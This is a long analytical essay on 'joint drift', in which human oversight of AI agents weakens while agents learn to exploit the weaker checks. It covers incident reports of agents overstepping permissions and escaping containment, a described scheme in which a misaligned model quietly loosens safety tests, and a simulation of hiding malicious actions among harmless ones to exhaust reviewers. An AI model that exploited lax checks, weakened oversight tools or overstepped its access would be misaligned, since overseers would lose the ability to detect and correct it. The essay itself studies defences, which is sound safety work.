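By a standard calculation, auditors would need to examine about 320 changes per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an exploit rate of 3% from one of 8%. The company could afford that audit, but all the changes from one retrained agent come from a single training run, and another run might have turned out differently. The company would therefore need several separately retrained agents in each condition, each with its own team, which would cost far more than the audit.

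### How close existing studies come

Some studies resemble one of the four conditions. Anthropic's paid testers and the volunteers in the flight simulations oversaw systems that did not learn from them. Rentschler and Roberts instead trained a model while keeping the amount of reliable checking fixed.

Together, these studies make it plausible that overseers start checking less on their own, and that a model trained under those lighter checks then gets worse. That influence would run only from people to the model. Even combined, the studies can't show how a model that has learned to exploit the checks affects how much people check, because in neither kind of study did people oversee a system that was learning from them.

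Agarwal and colleagues came closer to testing a case in which both sides can change, although their overseer was another AI model. In one run, this overseer almost stopped checking the other model, but that model did not get worse. The GitHub reviews and Anthropic's autonomy study followed real users, but neither measured exploits independently.

A company like Cursor, which already retrains its model on users' reactions, could probably run much of the experiment by keeping a random group of users on a frozen version for several months. It would still need an independent audit and a record of how much each user read.

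### Growing autonomy as a risk pathway

Some of the clearest descriptions of joint drift come from people reasoning about what could go wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) presents an outside review that took six people about a day a week for three months.

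One route to harm that Barrett and colleagues describe does not require a misaligned model. A team starts by giving an AI system low-risk work such as unit tests and documentation. The system does it well, so the team gives it more freedom and supervises it less, until it writes most of the new software. By then people no longer understand the code well enough to recognise when something has gone wrong. Barrett and colleagues call this "highly plausible" without strong oversight, and think an organisation has to actively resist it.

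In this account, the overseers change, but the model doesn't have to change in response. The next model could, however, because AI systems help build the tests and monitors that developers use on later models. If people review that work less carefully, the next model will face weaker checks.

Suppose a developer's tests catch 60% of exploits, and each new generation of tests, written by AI and reviewed less carefully, catches 10% fewer than the one before. The detection rate would fall to 54% and then to about 49%. At 49%, exploits would earn more reward than honest work on tasks where honest work succeeds half the time, even if the developer tested every output. This could happen without anyone cutting the checking rate or noticing a change in the tests.

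The numbers are invented, and the review has none for this route. Barrett and colleagues relied on the history of other industries and had little contact with DeepMind, whose safety case did not specify how staff oversee the model. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to find weaknesses in an argument but not to estimate how often they cause problems in practice. The review gives good reasons to measure oversight at DeepMind, but it is not evidence that anyone there has started checking less.

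### Accounts from people who oversee agents

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said that people who have to approve agents' actions repeatedly start by doing a good job, then do an okay one and "pretty quickly" do a poor one, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually miss a real emergency.

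This fits the decline among Anthropic's paid testers, but Brandwine gave no figures. He was also arguing for Amazon's alternative, in which whoever deploys an agent stays responsible for what it does without approving every step. The same account describes agents that fixate on a destructive action, such as deleting a database to upgrade it, and look for another route when they lack permission. Brandwine doesn't connect this behaviour to inattentive reviewers, so the account describes both halves of joint drift but doesn't show either influencing the other.

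In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quotes a similar argument by Johann Rehberger, who thinks companies lower their guard or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger is mainly worried about attackers who hide instructions in text that an AI system reads. Because these attackers adapt, checking could become dangerously weak even if the system never changed. Like Brandwine, Rehberger plausibly describes how people behave but does not measure it.

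Fieldwork shows in more detail why a check can fail. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology lab that tests whether AI agents can do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent all of them.

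That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the accepted range. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer. The researchers found the fault only when they looked at how the agent had done the work. A team that checked only final answers would have missed it, even if it had checked every one.

Checking the process as well as the answer takes much longer. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, an overseer would need half an hour to read them, so even a conscientious person might check only the answer.

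Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and failures are harder to notice. The lab's researchers were not complacent about the flies, but finding such failures was their job. The fieldwork explains how an overseer can miss an exploit on a given day, but it doesn't track how often people check an agent's work as its record improves.

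### Authority that agents were never meant to have

If people gradually hand over more than they intended, some of the consequences should appear in public records of AI failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public databases. In 44, permissions or decisions delegated for one purpose extended to other purposes. In 261, the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated in the current task. An incident could fall into more than one category.

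| | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 695 | 453 | 242 |
| Delegated authority overextended | 44 | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Task boundary crossed | 261 | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |

Overextended authority is about three times as common among high-autonomy incidents as among low-autonomy ones, while crossed boundaries are equally common in both. Wang and colleagues rightly don't conclude that authority spreads as agents become more independent, because the databases contain only failures that became public. An agent that takes down a service is more newsworthy than a chatbot that reveals an old file, so differences in reporting could explain the entire gap. The databases also don't record how many agents stayed within their limits.

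The incident closest to joint drift happened at Amazon in December 2025. Kiro, the company's coding agent, was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Kiro got its authority all at once, so this was not gradual drift. But the disruption was at least the second of its kind within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards. The case therefore gives some support to both sides, because people left a dangerous arrangement in place but corrected it once the damage was obvious.

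Other incidents show either the agent or the person drifting. Over three weeks, customers talked an Anthropic agent that ran an office vending business into discounts and free goods until the business went broke. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged on his fatal trip, despite repeated warnings. Wang and colleagues classify the first as one of 56 incidents of behavioural drift and the second as one of 54 incidents of unhealthy dependency. A researcher looking for joint drift could start with any incidents that belong to both categories.

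### Companies that tightened their checks

AI companies have also responded to incidents with more caution, which is the opposite of drift. In 2026, OpenAI restricted its own work at least three times after its models got past the controls on them.

The earliest case involved a model designed to work alone for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), previous models had usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one often looked for a way around it. OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused staff access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows whole sessions instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. Several weeks after restoring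 limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention.

This looks like the correction that the four-condition experiment might find, in which exploits lead to more checking, which is followed by fewer exploits. But OpenAI published no rates, and it changed the model and the monitoring together, so it is hard to say which change helped. It has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt people less often. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did this because many of the interruptions were false alarms, which would be sensible, or because staff felt they needed less protection after a few quiet weeks, which would be a first step towards drift.

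In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company then slowed down, partly by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks. The company also adopted a stricter rule for suspicious behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

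By the next incident, OpenAI had become quick to notice a problem but was still slow to stop it. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody stopped the run by hand until about two and a half hours later. Under the August rule, the run should have stopped about half an hour after the alert unless staff had cleared it.

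OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned the affected training run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in development in three months. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

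Some of the changes lasted. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that models must be reviewed before they move from research to staff use and again before release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also halts if the system itself fails. If the system had worked this way in September, and the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately decided to stop the run, the model would have had at most about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

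Anthropic tightened its controls too. After its models escaped from outside companies' test environments, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

These responses are strong evidence against a steady slide in which nobody reacts. They are also better documented than any example of a company whose checking and AI system got worse together. This may be partly because companies can easily see and report a pause, which has a date and a scope. If reviewers read a little less each month, there are few records of it unless someone is already measuring how much they read.

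The incidents that led to the pauses were also unusually visible. A model can trigger an alarm by contacting an outside chatbot, but a coding agent can fake a compiler without breaking any network rule. A company could therefore become much stricter about escapes while its engineers read less and less of the code.

The series of incidents also doesn't prove that the tightening failed. Suppose models break out of their restrictions 40 times in one quarter, and monitors catch 10 of these cases. The next quarter there are only 30, but better monitors catch 15. Known incidents have risen even though the true number has fallen. Outsiders can't interpret OpenAI's growing list of disclosures without knowing how much its monitoring improved.

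It is also too early to say how long the stricter checks will last. In the engineer's model, a burst of checking after an alarm could be the start of a stable balance or one part of a cycle. The pause lasted less than two weeks, so it would be more useful to see whether OpenAI still enforces the new reviews after a year without a serious incident.

### Better agents and less checking

A simpler explanation for lighter checking is that people have noticed AI systems improving. This is surely part of the reason, but an agent can improve overall while its exploits become more common.

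Suppose 9% of an agent's changes contain ordinary bugs and another 1% contain exploits. An engineer checks 80% of the changes and catches half of the flaws in those changes. A year later, a new version has bugs in only 2% of its changes but exploits in another 2%. The engineer now checks 40% of the changes and still catches half of the flaws in them.

| | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 10% | 4% |
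| Undetected flaws of any kind | 6% | 3.2% |
| Undetected exploits | 0.6% | 1.6% |

The company has fewer undetected flaws than before, so the engineer's decision looks reasonable, but undetected exploits have more than doubled. A study could therefore report either success or drift, depending on whether it measured only overall quality or only exploits.

Improvements in an agent could cause exploits to rise and checking to fall, even if the agent learned nothing from the lighter checking. A more capable agent may earn its users' trust by solving harder problems, and its capability may also help it find more gaps in the checking. Similarly, OpenAI observed that the persistence that makes a long-running model useful also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

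The four-condition experiment could separate these explanations. If growing ability alone causes the exploits, the retrained agents should exploit equally often whether their overseers check a fixed share of the work or choose how much to check. Outside an experiment, a company could keep the old version of its agent, give both versions the same new tasks and audit them equally. This would show whether the agent had changed or its work had become harder, but not why the agent had changed.

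### Competition on both sides

Competition could worsen both rates at once. A company in a hurry may train its models on tasks it hasn't checked for loopholes and ask each engineer to approve more of the results. Brandwine said that Amazon weighs the risk of untested software against "the risk of falling behind". Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, but that agreement might be difficult. The discussion of a joint pause suggests that slowing down alone would put a company at a disadvantage.

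OpenAI did pause alone, so competition doesn't always keep a company from slowing down. But the pause was short, and Siddiqui reports that the company was already so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage may have made slowing down easier to accept.

Competition and mutual reinforcement predict different results when a company changes how overseers' decisions affect training. Suppose a company sells two similar coding tools, which face the same rivals and deadlines, and retrains only one of them on users' approvals. If exploits rise equally in both, competition or some other shared cause could explain it. If they rise much more in the retrained tool, competition can't be the whole explanation. Randomly assigning teams within one company, as in the four-condition experiment, would test this more reliably.

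Competition may also start a loop that continues without it. A deadline could lead reviewers to skim for a month, and a model trained on that month's approvals might keep its new behavior after the deadline passed. If competition then eased, reviewers would check as often as before, but the model's exploit rate would not immediately return to its old level.

### Deliberate deception

An AI system might also exploit weak checks on purpose. Barrett and colleagues describe a misaligned model that weakens its developer's safety tools in small ways during routine work, for example by loosening the scoring of a safety test. A more capable successor could later take advantage of the weakened tools. They rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate but rising, and think the model wouldn't need to be especially stealthy because there is too much code for people to review closely.

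This would look a lot like joint drift from outside, since exploits would multiply where people had stopped checking. But a deceptive model could exploit lighter checking without retraining, as long as it could detect the change. In the experiment, the exploit rate of a deceptive frozen agent should therefore rise as its overseers check less, while that of a frozen agent that had only picked up bad habits should stay the same.

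A rise in the frozen agent's exploits would still not prove deception. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied changed its behaviour according to what it believed the grader rewarded. A model like that might exploit more when it saw that nobody was checking, without planning to weaken its developer's defences. The opposite result would also be hard to interpret, because a cautious, deceptive model might behave well until it was sure that nobody was checking.

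OpenAI's long-running model is a poor example of deception. In one case it worked around a control but said so openly, both to the user and in its written reasoning. Such openness is helpful, but it can't show for certain what a model is aiming at. According to Fortune, research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives.

The September escape also fits poorly with the simplest version of joint drift, in which a model repeats whatever its checkers have let pass. 北京商报 reports that the reward in that training run already penalised this kind of escape, and the model tried it anyway. The penalty may have come too rarely to change the model's behaviour, or the model may have learned from other tasks a more general habit of getting past obstacles. To find out, OpenAI would have to trace how often the model made similar attempts earlier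 in training and how many of them were caught.

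## What slows or stops the two from drifting together?

People often correct failures they can see, as when OpenAI paused training after its models escaped. Drift is harder to stop when exploits cause no alarm, when approvals become reward before anyone questions them, or when long queues leave reviewers too little attention to notice problems. These problems need different remedies, some of which compete for the same staff time.

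### A minimum number of random checks

In the engineer's model, checking collapsed because the overseer decided how much was needed based on the incidents that checks found. A fixed minimum prevents this. The team decides in advance how many changes it will check, software picks them at random after the agent has finished, and nobody may lower the number after a month with few incidents.

The minimum amount of checking depends on its purpose. To notice a problem, a team needs a certain number of checks, however many changes it ships. If *x* is the exploit rate and *d* is the fraction of exploits that checks catch, the chance that *n* checks all find nothing is (1 − *x* × *d*)ⁿ. With an exploit rate of 5% and checks that catch half of the exploits, the chance of finding nothing falls below 5% after 119 checks. To stop training from favouring exploits, the team needs to check a certain share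 of the changes. By the break-even formula, that share is 20% when honest work succeeds 90% of the time and checks catch half of the exploits.

| Changes a month | Checks needed to notice a 5% exploit rate | Checks needed to remove the advantage of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 119 (60%) | 40 (20%) |
| 1,000 | 119 (12%) | 200 (20%) |
| 5,000 | 119 (2.4%) | 1,000 (20%) |

Checking 10% of changes would neither reveal the problem nor make exploits less rewarding than honest work at 200 or 1,000 changes a month. At 5,000, it would reveal the problem, but exploits would still be rewarded more than honest work. The last column matters only if the results of checks are used in training, and less checking can sometimes be enough if the checks are very reliable. Rentschler and Roberts, for example, kept accuracy almost stable with true answers for 1% of problems.

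Airport security has a rule of this kind. National regulations can require staff to search a set percentage of bags by hand, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues mention in passing in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

The burden is mostly time. At fifteen minutes each, 119 checks take about 30 hours a month. A reviewer who can't spare that can still nominally meet the minimum by reading each change faster.

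### Measuring detection with planted errors

The most direct way to find out how many exploits reviewers catch is to plant some and count. Airports have tested screeners this way for years with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without the added picture.

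Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these planted images, which 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. The software added them to 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests of the X-ray checks by sending people through with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored better on the planted images were better at finding the real items. Each standard deviation in the planted score was associated with 48% higher odds of passing a covert test, roughly the difference between the average pass rate of 79% and a rate of 85%. The planted score therefore partly reflects how well screeners find real items, though other factors may also matter a lot.

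A team that oversees an agent can plant exploits to estimate what share its reviewers catch, which its incident reports don't show. Suppose reviewers check 240 changes in each of two quarters and find six exploits each time. The rate per check is 2.5% in both quarters, so nothing seems to have changed. But they caught 20 of 40 planted exploits in the first quarter and only 10 of 40 in the second. Dividing 2.5% by the share caught gives an estimated exploit rate of 5% in the first quarter and 10% in the second. These estimates are rough, since catching 10 of 40 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 14% to 40%, but they are still much better than assuming that detection never changes.

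Mitchell and colleagues propose planted errors for AI agents too, and suggest that missing one should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They would also test the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it admits that it can't. A software team would have to remove every planted flaw automatically as well, so that missed ones never reach customers.

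Planted errors lose their value as people get used to them. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose to about 90% and beyond, and with nearly everyone scoring close to the maximum, it became harder to tell from the scores who was good. In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener were enough for a moderately reliable score, one in which 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences. By the last half-year, it took 189. The screeners may have improved through training and experience, but they may also have come to recognise the images. The airport drew on about a thousand images for each type of machine and reported replacing at least a tenth each year, so many could have stayed in use for a long time.

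Some planted images are recognizably fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. About 34% looked artificial or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

This can inflate the score considerably. Screeners who spot that 34% at once and catch 70% of the realistic images will score 80%. A planted bug written in a different style from the agent's own code would have the same effect. Worse, a library of planted exploits contains only the kinds people have already thought of, while the optimizer keeps searching for others.

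### Do planted errors also keep people alert?

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. If code review works the same way, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's exploits as those exploits become rarer. Planting errors in the code they review would counter this by making errors common again.

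Whether this helps depends on why people miss rare things. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such tasks, separates sensitivity (how well someone can tell a target from its surroundings) from the criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting one). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say that no target was there, but their sensitivity did not consistently change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true shift may be somewhat smaller than the published average.

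Planted errors would then make reviewers more suspicious but no better at spotting errors. Chen and Howe found roughly this when they compared two ways of using the same amount of labour. In one, two people searched every image independently. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, where blurred discs stood in for tumours, the extra images raised both correct detections and false alarms. Searchers' ability to distinguish images with a target from those without stayed about the same, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, and none was a radiologist, so Chen and Howe could have missed a modest benefit.

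More suspicion may still be worthwhile in code review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain an exploit, and a reviewer catches half of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest changes. If the reviewer becomes suspicious enough to catch 70%, without getting better at telling exploits from honest changes, the standard theory implies that false alarms will rise to about 6%. The team then catches ten more exploits and investigates about 40 more honest changes. The extra work is justified if an exploit could expose a database, but not if it would only make a test meaningless for a week. False alarms also do more harm when the flags feed into training.

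The kind of error planted also matters. In one experiment that Chen and Howe describe, including a water bottle in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. By analogy, planting spelling mistakes and crude bugs would probably not help a reviewer notice faked test results.

Timing may matter as much. Researchers tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that airport screeners stayed sharper after such a burst, when weapons had become rare again. Chen and Howe estimate that the effect lasts only a few dozen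 images.

Bursts also fit the flight-simulation experiments better than a steady trickle does, since only the people whose software's reliability kept changing stayed alert. That is a reason to try bursts on code, but the tasks are too different for it to prove they would work.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every image whether they were right strengthened their bias towards answering "nothing there", probably because most of the feedback confirmed that an image was empty. A review tool should therefore show engineers the planted errors they missed, but perhaps not send a confirmation every time they correctly approve error-free work.

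### Keeping bad approvals out of training

An exploit that reviewers miss does more damage when their approval is used as reward. A developer can prevent this entirely by never training on approvals or using them to choose between versions of the system. But approvals are an easy way to learn what users want, so many developers will prefer to keep them and audit them before use. Mitchell and colleagues would accept training on approvals only after such an audit, with some independent measure of how well people were reviewing at the time.

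An audit doesn't have to be large if the work is easy. Take an agent whose honest attempts succeed 90% of the time and whose overseer checks 15% of its changes, catching half of the exploits in them. An exploit then earns 0.925 on average, slightly more than honest work. Before training, a second reviewer re-examines a random 5% of the changes that counted as successes, catches 80% of the exploits among them and sets their reward to 0. The average reward for an exploit falls to

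0.925 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.888,

which is less than honest work earns. But if honest attempts succeed only 30% of the time, the second reviewer would have to re-examine about 85% of the successes. On hard tasks, then, an audit costs nearly as much as doing the review properly the first time.

Planted errors could reduce the work of the audit. If a reviewer misses one, the developer might exclude the whole session from training, since the reviewer's other approvals in it are suspect too. But if an agent's long, dense outputs wear reviewers out, this may remove the sessions in which the agent behaved worst, letting it avoid the bad scores. Cursor's model avoided bad scores in a similar way when Cursor was discarding its invalid tool requests. Sending the sessions with missed errors to a fresh reviewer is safer than deleting them.

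Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's outputs become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. Such a change would be one of the few direct signs of a feedback loop, although a single trend could have another cause, such as a new type of task that arrives late in the day.

An audit does little good if the auditor wants the same answer as the original reviewer. The engineer with a deadline gains by approving the agent's work, just as the rating agencies gained by keeping the banks as customers. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit when its work passes review, and that employers should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. They did not test these proposals.

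Separating the reviewer from the engineer who asked for the change has a drawback, because that engineer usually knows best what the change was supposed to do. An outsider needs longer to reach the same understanding and may catch fewer exploits until then. The reviewer can also lose independence without any change to the organisation chart. This can happen as a release deadline approaches, if the reviewer and the engineer report to the same manager and that manager needs the release on time.

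### Fewer and better requests

A team can send its reviewers too many approval requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to study how often an agent should stop for approval if each request tires the reviewer a little. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately tricky, such as a disguised command to delete files. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard made of simple rules and a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100 and sent every action above a threshold to the reviewer.

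The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first. After a set number of reviews, each additional review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews has a 50% chance at the 50th and reaches the minimum at the 65th. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions that let the least danger through.

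| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, the team does better if the guard lets the least risky-looking third or so of actions through without review. Some of those actions are dangerous, but the reviewer catches more of the dangerous ones among the rest. When Turan left fatigue out and counted a missed catastrophe as fifty times worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to send the reviewer nearly everything. A team that designs its approval system as if reviewers never tire could therefore make itself less safe by sending them too many actions.

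An attacker can exploit the same simulated fatigue by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. With a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. With a guard that sent 26%, the attack never worked with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, and it reached its maximum success rate of about 80% at 250. The second guard delays the attack only if it scores the malicious action above its risk threshold. Otherwise, the action would go through without review.

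Turan acknowledges that the best share falls below 100% because of how the simulation models fatigue, and that the curve still has to be measured with real reviewers. The labels are also debatable. When Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, one called 87 of the actions safe and another only 45.

The assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes probably matters most. Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and showing them fewer prompts would not have fixed this. To catch more, a team has to change what it shows reviewers as well as how often it interrupts them.

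Mitchell and colleagues list several ways to improve human review of an agent's work. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present the related changes together. Software can check whatever needs no judgement, and the team can agree in advance on what the agent may do without asking. For the most consequential decisions, the reviewer can write down a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Anthropic's users rejected far more plans than individual prompts, which fits the first suggestion. Easier checks also help because people are more likely to keep doing them, as in the model by Bashir and colleagues.

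Any fixed rule about what to send for review grows weaker over time, because an agent trained against the guard could learn to keep its exploits just below the threshold, where nobody looks. The team therefore needs to spot-check a random sample of the actions that the guard lets through.

### Breaks, rotation and practice without AI

European rules require airport screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 continuous minutes of inspecting X-ray images. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested this limit over four months at a working airport. In the study, 22 screeners could continue for up to an hour while 19 others kept to 20 minutes, and planted threats were used to measure detection. Among those who continued, detection stayed steady at low and average workloads. It fell over time only when bags came quickly, because the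 screeners sped up.

An earlier airport study that they cite found the same pattern. When screeners had to inspect more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 87% over half an hour, but at a slower pace it didn't drop. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found that ten-minute breaks during a simulated hour of screening made people less distressed but no better at the task. People who worked straight through didn't get worse.

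*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that experts reading mammograms mostly improved as they went on. One likely reason is that they can look at each image for as long as they need, whereas a blip on a radar screen disappears. An engineer reading code has the same freedom when the queue is short but has to hurry when it is long. Breaks would probably be most useful to people who click through rapid permission prompts, though reducing the number of prompts might help them more.

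None of these experiments involved AI oversight. Anthropic's testers got worse during a session, which makes breaks worth trying, but the decline alone doesn't show that breaks would help.

Other fields also use rotation. The screeners in the four-year study moved between four positions at the checkpoint, usually about every 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. Working without AI some of the time should also slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge worried about, because reviewers would keep writing some of the code themselves. An engineer who worked without AI one day a week would give up about a fifth of the time the agent saves. Managers would probably cut that day first in a busy month, since the loss of skill wouldn't show for a long time.

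Frequent rotation also has a drawback, because a reviewer who stays with one agent may learn where it cuts corners. A team could test whether rotating or long-term reviewers catch more exploits by planting comparable ones for both groups.

### Can AI do the checking instead?

An AI checker doesn't get tired, and software can force it to look at every change. But if it is allowed to decide whether to check, it can stop checking, as the auditor that Agarwal and colleagues trained nearly did. Something similar happens without any training when a model remembers how its teammates have performed.

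*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) used a survival game to compare how often models checked answers when they remembered earlier games with a reliable teammate and when they had no memory of those games. Three copies of a model and one scripted teammate each hold the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes only if somebody submits all four answers correctly. An agent can either pay a coin to work through another's puzzle or trust the answer it is given, but submitting a wrong answer kills the agent. If nobody submits anything in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random.

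| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with a reliable teammate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% (could be chance) |

Most of the models clearly responded to a teammate's good record, perhaps too readily. One Opus agent justified its trust by saying eight games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern". But a teammate who failed in 31% of games would still get through eight without failing about one time in twenty.

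The models also corrected themselves after a teammate failed. When the teammate was reliable for three games and then failed twice, Opus made 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when there were no failures, and Sonnet made 2.87, compared with 2.20. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the culprit, up from 7% without memory, while the two Claude models spread theirs over the whole team. Two failures in a row left much more suspicion than two failures several games apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit in the first case and 24% in the second. An AI checker like this might never recognize a pattern in exploits that surface months apart.

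The experiments were small, with five runs per model for the reliable teammate, and the puzzles were much simpler than code. The teammate followed a script, so it couldn't take advantage of lighter checking. Its mistakes also left traces, because agents either disagreed about an answer or died from using it. A successful exploit leaves no such traces, so the correction in this game most resembles what happens after a visible failure.

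Telling AI agents to check everything doesn't solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking its teammates and had the lowest score in every version of the game. In the versions with failures, 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted an answer. Chen's results suggest a neater remedy, withholding the record of past results. The versions without memory kept checking because they had no history of good results to rely on. A developer can withhold the record from an AI checker but not from an engineer. Checking then costs more, and the checker can't concentrate on the agent that failed yesterday.

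Withholding the record protects the checking rate but not the detection probability. If training rewards an agent for passing a fixed AI checker, the agent can learn what the checker misses. Rentschler and Roberts found that adding more models may only delay this. Somebody still has to test the checker with planted exploits and compare some of its verdicts with more reliable ones.

### When the remedies get in each other's way

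Most of these remedies take time from the people whose attention they are supposed to protect. The engineer with ten hours a week for review has about 40 a month. The 119 random checks take 30 of those hours, and the 13 planted errors take another three. That leaves about seven hours, enough to carefully read 27 or 28 of the changes that look most dangerous.

If the engineer halves the time spent on each random check to free up time for other work, and each check becomes half as likely to catch an exploit, the chance that 119 checks will reveal a 5% exploit rate falls from 95% to 78%. Since the team can't get the full benefit of every remedy from the same 40 hours, it can hire another reviewer, slow the agent down or accept that it will notice problems later.

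Measuring reviewers creates other problems. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, disagreement that fades, and reviewers who stop asking questions. They warn that an employer could use the same data to judge staff, and that such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to stop working once people aim for them. For example, reviewers can leave files open to add minutes to their review time, or reject a few harmless changes to raise their rejection count.

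Planted errors are harder to game, but they can still be gamed. Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and that European rules require extra training for those who score too low. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners may then search for signs of a fake image instead of for weapons. Screeners would then be learning the measure and neglecting the task, as the coding agent does with visible tests.

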